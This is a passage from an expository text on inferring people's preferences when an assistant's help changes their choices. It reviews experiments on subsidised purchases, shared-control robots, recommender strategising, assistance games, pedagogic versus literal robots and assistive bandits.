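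Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They sold bottles of Clorin, a chlorine solution for disinfecting drinking water, door to door to about 1,000 households in Lusaka, Zambia. A bottle treats about a month's water for a family of six, and local shops sold it for 800 to 1,000 kwacha (about $0.25 to $0.30). Each household got a single offer at a random price no higher than the shop price. If the household agreed to buy, the seller announced an unexpected, random discount. About two weeks later, the researchers returned to ask about the Clorin and test the household's stored water for chlorine.

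Suppose one household agrees to pay 700 kwacha for a bottle of Clorin and then gets a discount that lowers the price to 300. A second household agrees to pay 300 and gets no discount. Both pay the same amount, but only the first has shown that it values the bottle at 700 or more. If households like the first use more Clorin than households like the second, screening must be the reason. A third household agrees to pay 700 and gets no discount. The first and third households have shown the same thing about how they value the bottle and differ only in what they paid, so a gap in use between households like these two would be a sunk-cost effect.

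Like the assistant's card in the wine shop, the discount comes as a surprise after the person has chosen. Cohen and Dupas did something similar in Kenya. On unannounced days, they invited women who had already put the money for a net on the counter to draw an envelope, which might hold a discount or a free net.

In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues found strong evidence of screening. Among households that ended up paying the same amount, those that had agreed to a higher price were more likely to have Clorin in their water. J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty, reports that a 10% higher offer was associated with 4% more use among buyers. Willingness to pay also predicted use better than the best combination of household characteristics recorded beforehand. The price families agreed to pay revealed part of what they knew about their future behaviour that a survey of their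 circumstances had not captured.

The researchers found no consistent sign of a sunk-cost effect, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out one about as large as the screening effect. They found only weak evidence that people use a product more when they pay something for it than when they pay nothing. Cohen and Dupas found no significant sunk-cost effect in Kenya either. So an assistant that pays for household goods of this kind probably doesn't make people use them less, though it does lose the information that the price would have given.

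The reason screening appeared in Zambia and not in Kenya is less clear. The Kenyan estimates may be too imprecise to show it. Ability to pay may also explain part of the difference, because refusing a product is better evidence of how much a person wants it when nearly everyone can afford it. Clorin was cheap even by local standards, since a week's cooking oil for a family of six cost about five times as much as a bottle. J-PAL reports no evidence that higher prices screened out poorer households.

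Even in Zambia, a purchase didn't show why a household wanted the product. Clorin is a bleach, and households that didn't put it in their drinking water seem to have used it mostly for cleaning. If an assistant saw such a household buy Clorin and concluded that the household was worried about its water, the assistant might buy it a filter.

### How shared-control robots guess a goal

In the experiments so far, help changed only the price. A robot that helps a person move changes the result of each action, which gives them a reason to act differently even when no money is involved. In this arrangement, which engineers call shared control, the person steers with a joystick or keyboard, the robot estimates where they are trying to go, and its motors carry out a blend of the person's command and its own. People with limited movement can use it to drive a wheelchair or pick up food with a robot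 arm.

The guess usually comes from Bayes' rule. The designer lists the possible goals, such as the cups on a table, and gives each a starting probability. The robot then multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely the person's latest input would be if that were the goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(g | u) ∝ exp(β·Q_g(u)) · P(g),

where u is the input, g is a goal and Q_g(u) measures how well the input serves that goal. The exponential is the noisy-rational choice rule again, applied to movements of a joystick.

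Suppose there is a cup on the left and another on the right, and the robot starts with even odds. If a push to the left is three times as likely from someone who wants the left cup, one push raises the probability of that cup to 75%, a second to 90% and a third to 96%. The robot next works out the best move towards each cup and averages these moves, giving more weight to the likelier cup. Call the result a. The arm then moves by

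γ·u + (1 − γ)·a,

where γ is the share of control that the person keeps. At γ = 1 the robot does nothing, and at γ = 0 the person's input affects the movement only through the robot's guess about the goal.

The weak point is that the robot calculates the probability of each input as though the person were steering an ordinary machine. Designers generally assume that adding assistance doesn't change people's inputs. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, explain that this assumption avoids a circularity, because otherwise the robot would have to adapt to a user who was adapting to the robot. An assistant that sets its subsidy from subsidised choices faces the same circularity. But users can see that the machine isn't moving as they directed, and people generally learn to control a machine by watching how it responds.

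### Steering with and against assistance

Aronson and Short tested the assumption in two studies. In the first, 24 people, nearly all of them students, used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting across a screen. The ball crossed the window in well under a second, so precise steering was hard. Everyone played three one-minute games in a balanced order. Players controlled the ball directly in one game, and the robot supplied half of each movement in another and all of it in the remaining one. When the robot supplied all the movement, the keys affected only its guess about which bubble the player wanted.

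After each game, the players described their strategies, and the researchers sorted the answers by theme. The table gives the number of players, out of 24, whose answers fitted each theme.

| Strategy described | Direct control | Half assistance | Full assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic of their own | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Aiming for clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Giving only a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
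| Following the robot's lead | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving very little input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With half assistance, many players pointed the ball roughly towards a group of bubbles and left the details to the robot. One said that they had "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". With full assistance, several players just held down a key. In the recorded keystrokes, players changed direction most under direct control, less with half assistance and least with full assistance, and all three differences were statistically significant. The researchers chose this measure after reading the players' answers, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but it does suggest that the players did what they described.

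The robot's formula fits these inputs badly. When a player held down the left arrow without thinking, the formula counted each moment as further evidence that they wanted a bubble on the left. A player aiming at a cluster had no single target to infer. In this game such mistakes didn't lower players' scores, because every bubble was worth the same 10 points, and players popped the most bubbles with full assistance. The bubbles' equal value may also be why players were so willing to stop steering. A player who wanted a particular bubble would have had a reason to keep correcting the robot.

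The second study used a real robot arm whose assistance pulled the wrong way. In a public walkway, 30 people tried to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The robot's list of possible goals contained three points around the edge of the table but neither cup. At the baseline setting, the person and the robot each supplied half the movement.

To hold the arm still above a cup under these conditions, the person has to cancel the robot's pull. With equal shares, the arm stops only when u = −a, so they must push directly away from the point the robot has guessed. If the robot treats this as ordinary steering, it will infer that the person wants to go to the far side of the table, when they actually want the arm to stay where it is. When the robot's guess changes, its pull changes direction, and the person has to push in a different direction even though their goal is the same.

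Participants first made four attempts each at the baseline setting and grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts (35%). The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to suit each person. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once moved to an easier setting, in which the arm was slower and they supplied 80% of the movement. They succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Nine people stayed at the baseline and succeeded in 16 of 36. The remaining five moved to a harder setting, in which they supplied only 20% of the movement, and succeeded in 10 of 20. At that setting even a full push can't cancel a full-strength pull, but pulls towards different points can partly balance. Some participants described finding places where the arm stayed still with hardly any input.

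Aronson and Short argue that people could not have done this well without adapting to the robot, but this doesn't quite follow, because someone who always pushes towards the cup from wherever the arm is will correct some of the robot's errors without changing their approach. The study also had no group working without assistance, so nobody knows how much the robot's pull lowered the success rate. Participants averaged 0.3 more successes in their later attempts at each setting than in their earlier ones, but they had no practice beforehand and might have improved just as much with an unfamiliar arm that didn't interfere.

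Their descriptions of what they did are more informative. One person said they first moved the joystick around to see how the arm would respond. A robot that assumes every movement aims at a goal will treat these test movements as evidence of what the person wants. The bubble game is still better evidence that assistance changes people's inputs, because the same players steered with and without assistance.

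### When the robot shows its guess

The players in these studies had to work out the robot's guess from its movements. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, by Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues at Virginia Tech, tested what happens when the robot displays its guess. The screen showed a probability for each object, such as 50%, 35% and 15%. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a robot arm's movement and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. In a laboratory study, ten people used a gamepad to guide a real arm to a green cube. Everyone did each task with and without the display, and the robot used the same method to make its guesses either way.

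In both studies, people gave significantly less input when they could see the robot's guess. The researchers conclude that people let go when the guess is right and intervene more when it is wrong. But their reported tests cover only total input, so the data support the claim about letting go better than the claim about intervening.

Displaying the robot's prediction changes what it means when someone stops steering. A person who lets go of the gamepad without a display may be unsure what the robot is doing, but if a display shows the right object at 80%, they have probably let go because they are satisfied. A robot that learns only from pushes on the gamepad learns nothing when someone lets go, with or without a display.

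The researchers therefore gave the robot a new model of the user. In the old model, the person considers how far an input takes the arm from the goal and how much effort it requires, and tries to keep both low. In the new one, the robot multiplies the effort by the probability it has displayed for that goal, on the assumption that people don't want to work for something the robot is already going to do, but will readily make an effort to correct it.

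For example, suppose the display gives the fork 80% and the spoon 20%, with the fork to the right and the spoon to the left. The user pushes one unit to the left. If β is 1, this push is about 7.4 times as likely in the old model from someone who wants the spoon as from someone who wants the fork, which raises the spoon's probability from 20% to 65%. In the new model it is about 13.5 times as likely, which raises the probability to 77%. Because the new model takes into account what the user could see when they pushed, a push to the right, towards the object the robot already favours, is weaker evidence than in the old model.

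The group tried the new method with 12 people on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker and bringing it to a plate. In every task, people gave less input than with the old method, whether or not the old method had a display. They also rated the robot's predictions as better. However, the new method also gave the robot a growing share of control whenever the person let go, which alone could have reduced the input. The group didn't report how often the robot predicted the right object with either method.

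### Listeners who know the system is learning

People who steer a robot want its help straight away, but people who use a recommendation system may also be thinking about what it will offer them later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether this changes what people do. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song. The player picked songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

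The researchers told half of the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers also told one random group that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group got no such information.

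People in the group told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time. The groups were random and the songs came from the same pool, so their tastes can't have differed nearly that much. An observer who took each rating as a plain report of taste would have wrongly concluded that the first group had opinions on about 80% more songs.

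Participants who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who didn't, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and listened to each song for less time. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people giving up some enjoyment of the music to hurry through the songs and give the system more feedback.

Participants may have just been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. For example, people told that a system takes likes into account may use the like button to be cooperative. Cen and colleagues reply that the group told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than the group told nothing, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. They also note that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which would have made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing.

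One result fits their explanation less well. If people use the like button to influence their recommendations, then telling them that likes matter should have the most effect on those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people who expected recommendations assumed from experience that likes were the best way to shape their recommendations, whatever the instructions said. That may be right, but some participants may instead have responded to the instructions without thinking about recommendations.

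The participants' accounts show more directly that some of them were thinking ahead. One wrote, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink", and had given the song a "like" to hear more bands of that kind. Others said they avoided giving a "like" to songs they enjoyed, because they didn't want a stream of similar ones. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times. On average, it classed 47% as clear cases of people adapting to the algorithms they use in everyday life, 28% as clear cases of not doing so and the rest as unclear. The results varied a lot between runs, and the 47% is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

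These accounts also show why this behaviour is harder to correct for than a subsidy. An observer who overlooks a subsidy always overestimates how much a person values the more expensive option. With likes, the observer can err in either direction, because one listener clicks "like" on a song they hate and another ignores a song they love. To interpret either choice, the observer needs to know what the listener thinks the system will do with the information.

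### From group averages to one person

An assistant could use results like these as a starting point for estimating what a person would have chosen without help. Suppose it sees a woman in western Kenya take a free net and knows nothing else about her. If everyone who would buy a net would also take one free, the clinic figures imply a 93% chance that she would have paid 10 shillings, an 83% chance for 20 shillings and a 41% chance for 40. These estimates are far better than assuming that she would have paid the full $6.

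The bed-net results are averages over many women, and they describe one product at four low prices. They don't show whether a particular woman would have bought the net, what she would have given up to get it, or what she would pay for a school uniform. None of the other experiments measures a whole utility function either. The RAND estimate is for total medical spending, and the music study's results are counts of clicks. Cen and colleagues can't say how many of their participants changed their behaviour, because they never observed the same person under both descriptions of the study.

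Most of the tasks were also short or simple. The bubble games lasted one minute and the music sessions five. People may use the same assistant for years and form firm beliefs about how it works, so they might adapt more than the participants did, or they might stop thinking about it. Aronson and Short chose simple tasks so that people could learn them quickly, and say that the results may not carry over to complex ones. Cen and colleagues are unsure whether their results would hold where more is at stake, as in news or hiring.

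Watching the same person with and without help would give a more direct answer. This is easy in a game, where each round starts afresh, but much harder with purchases, because the first choice affects the second. A woman who has just received a free net has little reason to buy another, so offering her one at full price the next day would not show whether she would have bought one without help.

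## When the person chooses in order to inform the assistant

The listener who clicked "like" on a song they hated was making a signalling choice, meant to change what the system would play later. An assistant that knows the person is trying to inform it can sometimes learn more from such a choice than from an unaided one, if both interpret the choice the same way.

### The assistance game

The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the standard mathematical form of this situation. The person and the robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, and the person knows those probabilities. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot's only aim is the person's reward, so it has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason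 to teach it, although the rules don't explicitly include learning or teaching.

In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a model of an assistant that helps someone whose goal it can't see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this earlier model treats the person as part of the environment. The person's behaviour reveals the goal, but the person never adjusts that behaviour to help the assistant learn. In an assistance game, the person is a player too, and can accept a worse result now if that leads the assistant to do better later.

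The best pair of strategies is hard to compute in general, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can discard the history of the game and keep only its current probabilities for θ. They also show that once the robot is acting alone and has nothing more to learn, it does best by acting as if θ equaled its average under those probabilities.

### Paperclips and staples

In their example, the person and the robot each move once. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what the person made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

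A person with no robot to think about would get 2θ from two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) from two staples and 1 from one of each. They would make two paperclips if θ is above one half and two staples if it is below. If θ is exactly one half, the three options are equally good, so the person would never have a reason to prefer one of each.

Now suppose the robot responds in the obvious way, with 90 of whatever the person made two of, or 50 of each if the person made one of each. Counting both moves, the person's total is

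- 92θ for starting with two paperclips,
- 51 for starting with one of each,
- 92(1 − θ) for starting with two staples.

Making one of each is best when its total, 51, is at least as large as both of the other totals. The first comparison gives θ ≤ 51/92 and the second gives θ ≥ 41/92, so the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, they slightly prefer staples, so making one of each is worth 0.02 less to them than making two staples. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

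The robot's replies must also be the best ones given how the person now chooses. If the person chooses two staples, θ lies between 0 and 41/92 and averages about 0.223. Ninety staples are then worth 69.9 on average, compared with 50 for 50 of each and 20.1 for 90 paperclips. If the person chooses two paperclips, the same figures apply with the goods swapped. If the person chooses one of each, θ averages one half, so 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of either kind are worth 45. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

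The person signals only when doing so gains more than it loses. If the robot knew θ, it would make 50 of each for any value between 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider range than 41/92 to 51/92. Just inside the edges of that wider range, signaling would lose the person more on their own two items than they would gain from the robot's better choice.

### Two ways to read the same choice

The table gives the values of θ an observer would infer from each choice, depending on whether the observer reads the choice as unaided or as a signal.

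| The person makes | Read as an unaided choice | Read as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | Below 0.5 | Below 0.446 |
| One of each | Exactly 0.5 | 0.446 to 0.554 |
| Two paperclips | Above 0.5 | Above 0.554 |

An unaided choice always narrows the possible values to half. A signalling choice, if read correctly, narrows them to 41% on average, because the person now has a reason to choose the third option. The prospect of help makes choices more informative here, whereas a subsidy of unknown size can only make them less informative.

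In this game, the robot makes the same replies under either reading, so a misreading does no harm until somebody uses the estimate for something else. Suppose θ is 0.45 and the person makes one paperclip and one staple. An observer who reads this as an unaided choice concludes that the person values the two goods equally and would gladly trade 100 staples for 101 paperclips. In that trade, the person would give up goods worth 55 for goods worth about 45. The opposite mistake is to assume that the person is signalling when they are ignoring the robot. The observer then excludes the true θ whenever it lies in the middle range, which happens 11% of the time.

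In another equilibrium, both sides understand two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. Someone who wants only staples then makes two useless paperclips and receives 90 staples. Neither side gains by changing alone, because the person's two items matter so little beside the robot's 90. But if the person makes what they want and the robot still interprets it in reverse, the same person makes two staples, receives 90 paperclips and ends up with 2 staples instead of 92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of strategies as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and leave open how they would come to agree.

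### Teaching by demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a longer game, in which the person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then acts alone from a random starting point. Some areas of the grid are worth more than others, and only the person knows which. An expert demonstration collects as much reward as possible along the way. An instructive demonstration gives up some of it to show the robot more. To choose one, the simulated person looked for the path τ with the highest value of

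φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) records how much of each kind of terrain the path covers, φ_θ is the record that the robot would expect on average from someone with these preferences, and η is the weight on teaching. In the researchers' illustration, the expert goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visits both valuable areas.

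The experiment used 500 randomly drawn reward functions and tested both kinds of demonstration on each, with either three or ten kinds of terrain. The robot used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes noisy-rational choice. After instructive demonstrations, it lost less reward through its errors about θ, and its estimates were also closer to the truth on both other measures. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which a real person would not, so the result shows how much teaching could help under ideal conditions.

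A second simulation varied how noisy the robot expected the person's behaviour to be. The person could teach the robot best when it expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what the person does. One that expects perfect behaviour is also hard to teach, because many reward functions have the same best path and the person can't show the robot which of them is right.

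### Literal and pedagogic people

In these simulations the person taught, but the robot still interpreted each path as an expert's. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare all four pairings of a literal or pedagogic person with a literal or pedagogic robot. A literal person acts as if alone, and a pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

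In one illustration, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person is actually literal, grass may be allowed even though the pedagogic robot is certain that it isn't. If the person is pedagogic, the literal robot updates in the right direction but too little.

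Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the two share a payoff. If U(person, robot) is that payoff, then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A pedagogic robot with a literal person therefore never does better than any other combination. This compares worst cases, so it doesn't settle which robot to build when most people teach, because the gain from understanding the teachers may outweigh the loss from misreading everyone else.

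To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Half of the conditions rewarded participants only for their own points. In the other half, participants knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. Those participants more often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles, which gives the learner information without a penalty.

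Milli and Dragan had both robots infer from the recorded paths which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone taught. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people who had a reason to teach, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of those who had no such reason. In simulations in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody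 has identified.

A more accurate model of the person may not solve this. Milli and Dragan found that an even mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone, yet a robot using the mixture was no better at guessing what the teachers wanted. They prove with a small example that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse guesses about their goals. In that example, the robot assumes that two goals are equally common when one occurs twice as often in the data, and the less accurate model happens to cancel the error. A robot with the right starting probabilities would have done better with the more accurate model, but designers rarely know those probabilities either.

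### When a literal robot can't be corrected

The case for reading choices as signals is strongest when a robot that takes them literally would leave the person with no way to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another. The person will place a third block, and the robot a fourth. The person may want either both of these blocks at the side (goal A) or one at the side and one on top, in either order (goal B).

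Suppose that a literal robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants A. The person does want A and places a block at the side. Someone who wants B would do the same half the time, so the probability of A rises only to one third. In general, a starting probability of b rises to 2b/(1 + b). B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have been sure of B. The person therefore can't prevent this mistake whenever b is below one third, however rational the robot believes them to be.

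A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wants B would have put the first block on top, which is just as good for building B and leaves no doubt about the goal. So it takes a block at the side to mean A, and completes A. Each goal has its own first move, so the person can signal either one without delaying the work. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games with this property, a single round of reasoning about the other player is enough to achieve the best possible result.

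They also reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does and so gives them more control, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. The block game can test this claim. With a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B, the chances of completing the right shape are as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person builds as if alone | 80% | 60% |
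| Person signals | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time whoever it works with. The pedagogic robot always builds A for people who want it, but it fails half of the literal people who want B, because they happened to start at the side. The order of the four results agrees with Milli and Dragan's proof. The pedagogic robot is better if more than half of people signal. It also lets everyone get what they want once they know the code, while the literal robot never builds A for someone who wants it.

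People might not find the code by themselves. The first move on top is better for B only because the person imagines that the robot sometimes slips and might respond to a block at the side with another at the side. If the robot seldom slips, the advantage is tiny. With b at 20% and β at 10 per point for the robot, it is about 0.0025 points in a game where success is worth 2 points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculation, not with people, so nobody yet knows how many people would start with the clear move unprompted.

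### An assistant that learned from recorded play

The games so far have a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which a person and an assistant build a house together in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

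The formal model assumes that the person's moves depend only on the goal and on what has been built so far. This leaves out a person who keeps track of what the assistant already believes and teaches it only what it has yet to learn. But it simplifies the problem, because the assistant can treat the person's strategy as fixed and work out its best response. The assistant does this with a search over possible sequences of moves and a neural network that predicts both the plan and the person's next move.

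The assistant still needs a model of the person to train with. *AssistanceZero* compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses, half of the time alone and half with an expert human helper. The table shows six of the models. A model's prediction error is higher when it gave a low probability to the moves that people made.

| Model of the person | Error, building alone | Error, building with help | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
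|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation of people with help | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation of both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation of both, plus planning | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | | | 80% |

The noisy-rational model, which most methods in this field rely on, predicted people worst and built far faster than they did. The model trained on people building alone was slightly worse at predicting helped players than the model trained on helped players. This would be expected if help changes people's moves, but the difference is small and comes from only five people. The researchers chose the last model because it predicted people well and built at about their speed.

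Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with the human helper. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when they built alone.

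The study did not test whether players chose their moves to inform the assistant, though the assistant sometimes seemed to treat moves as signals. When a player dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside, and when a player removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the row. But a player who wasn't trying to tell the assistant anything would also start by removing one block, and an assistant that knows what houses look like could guess the rest.

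### Telling the assistant directly

A person who can tell the assistant what they like has less need to teach it through what they make or buy. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models assistance as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. Here the person sends a list of their choices between options, and the robot uses it to estimate their utility function and pick a new option that might improve on the current state. The robot can then carry out the new option, do nothing or leave the decision to the person.

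They show that an honest list is always the person's best message, because the robot will do whatever it believes is best for the person, and misleading it can only lead to worse decisions. This is consistent with the paperclip game, where someone who slightly prefers staples makes one of each, because the message in that game is also a product, and the person has to balance its value against the information it gives the robot. If the person could tell the robot θ directly, they would make the two items they liked best and the robot would still know what to do. The average total would be 69.28, compared with 69.27 when the person signals through what they make and 69 when they choose as if alone. Signalling therefore achieves about 98% of the gain from stating θ directly, although that gain is small in this game.

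Honesty is best only if the message can express what the person means. A listener who has only a "like" button can't report that they hate the song but love the band, so they have to choose which of the two to misreport.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe an exception for people who make mistakes. Suppose a new option would be better for someone, but a lapse of judgment makes them favour the old one. If they know in advance that they will favour it, they will want to send a message that leads the robot to the same mistaken conclusion. The researchers expect honesty to be the better strategy in the long run, because the next lapse may be in the opposite direction, but leave the proof to later work.

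If messages take effort, the robot should ask the person to decide only when the expected improvement is worth more than the effort, and a robot that is already certain should never ask. (A later section covers which questions an assistant should choose.)

### Working out a code over many rounds

A person and an assistant who can't agree on a code beforehand may still develop one through use. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then see the reward, although a real assistant seldom learns exactly how well it did.

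They measure success by assistance regret, which is

α × (the most that any fixed pair of strategies would have earned) − (what the two actually earned).

A fixed pair of strategies is in effect a code, because it specifies what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. If α is 1, the comparison is with the best code anyone could have chosen with hindsight, and a smaller α makes the target easier to meet.

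The number of possible codes grows very quickly. With ten preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues still give efficient methods for both sides when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The person works out a good code from past preferences and changes it rarely. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of the person's actions, learns which response to that action earns the most, and adapts quickly when the code changes.

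Under these methods, regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on how to spell out a new code through a string of actions, regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. The actions in such a string are not evidence of what the person wants in those rounds, so an observer who treated them as ordinary choices would mistake parts of a code for preferences.

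No efficient method can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e unless RP and NP are the same class of computational problems, which most experts believe they are not. Suppose a person has three buttons and an assistant can cook twenty meals, each of which suits some of the person's moods. The best code assigns a meal to each button so that the three meals together suit as many moods as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e on it is intractable in general. The obstacle is therefore computational, and it remains even when the person and the assistant want exactly the same thing. However, it concerns the hardest cases as the numbers of buttons and meals grow. With three buttons and twenty meals, a computer can check every code instantly.

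The guarantees also require that the person's preferences don't depend on what happens in the game. If an adversary could choose each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the average shortfall might never shrink.

### How much calculation teaching takes

An obvious objection is that people don't compute equilibria. A person making paperclips won't work out that they should switch at 41/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a designer can't program a person to follow a coordinated strategy, but suggest the theory might help train people to teach better.

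But people do teach to some extent without any such calculation, as most of Ho's participants did when they had a reason to. Teaching also doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Suppose that the person in the paperclip game makes one of each whenever θ is within some distance d of one half. Compared with choosing as if alone, this changes their average total by

10d − 92d².

The best value of d is 5/92, or about 0.054, which gives the equilibrium and a gain of 0.27. Someone who teaches less, with d at 0.02, gains 0.16, and someone who teaches more, with d at 0.1, gains 0.08. Teaching causes a loss only when d exceeds about 0.109. A person who made one of each across the whole middle third of the range would lose 0.89 on average, because the robot would often make 50 of each for someone with a clear preference.

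So the person benefits even from rough teaching, but an observer who wants to infer θ needs to know how much the person teaches. If the observer knows only that d is between zero and 0.109, they can infer from a choice of two staples only that θ is below 0.5, which they could also have inferred from an unaided choice. From a choice of one of each, they can infer that θ is between 0.391 and 0.609, a range twice as wide as in the equilibrium.

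## When the help changes what the person knows or wants

The people in the assistance games above know what they want and only have to show it. Someone who has just started drinking wine doesn't know yet which wines they like, and an assistant that picks the bottles also decides what they find out about their taste. Over time, its choices may change that taste too.

### Learning by trying

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who can learn what they like only by trying it. They start from a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates, and has to divide the plays between testing machines and using the best one found so far. Chan and colleagues add an assistant that stands between the person and the machines. Each round has three steps:

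1. The person asks for an option, based on what they have tried so far and how much they enjoyed it.
2. The assistant, which remembers every earlier request and what it did in response, picks an option. It may pick a different one from the one the person asked for.
3. The person gets that option and finds out how good it is. The assistant does not.

Both want to keep regret low. Regret is the average reward of the best option minus the average reward of the option picked, added up over all rounds.

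If the person already knows what they like and makes only occasional mistakes, the assistant can pick whatever they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. For someone learning from scratch, regret can keep growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even with the best strategy.

The same rule can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose someone knows they enjoy their usual wine on half of all evenings. They would enjoy a new wine on 80% of evenings, but at first they think any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. They try the new wine first. If that bottle disappoints them, which happens one time in five, their estimate of how often they would enjoy the new wine drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so they ask for the usual wine the next evening. The assistant serves whatever the person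 has asked for most often and breaks ties by the latest request, so it serves the usual wine from then on. The person never tastes the new wine again, so they can't correct their estimate, and they lose 30 good evenings in every hundred.

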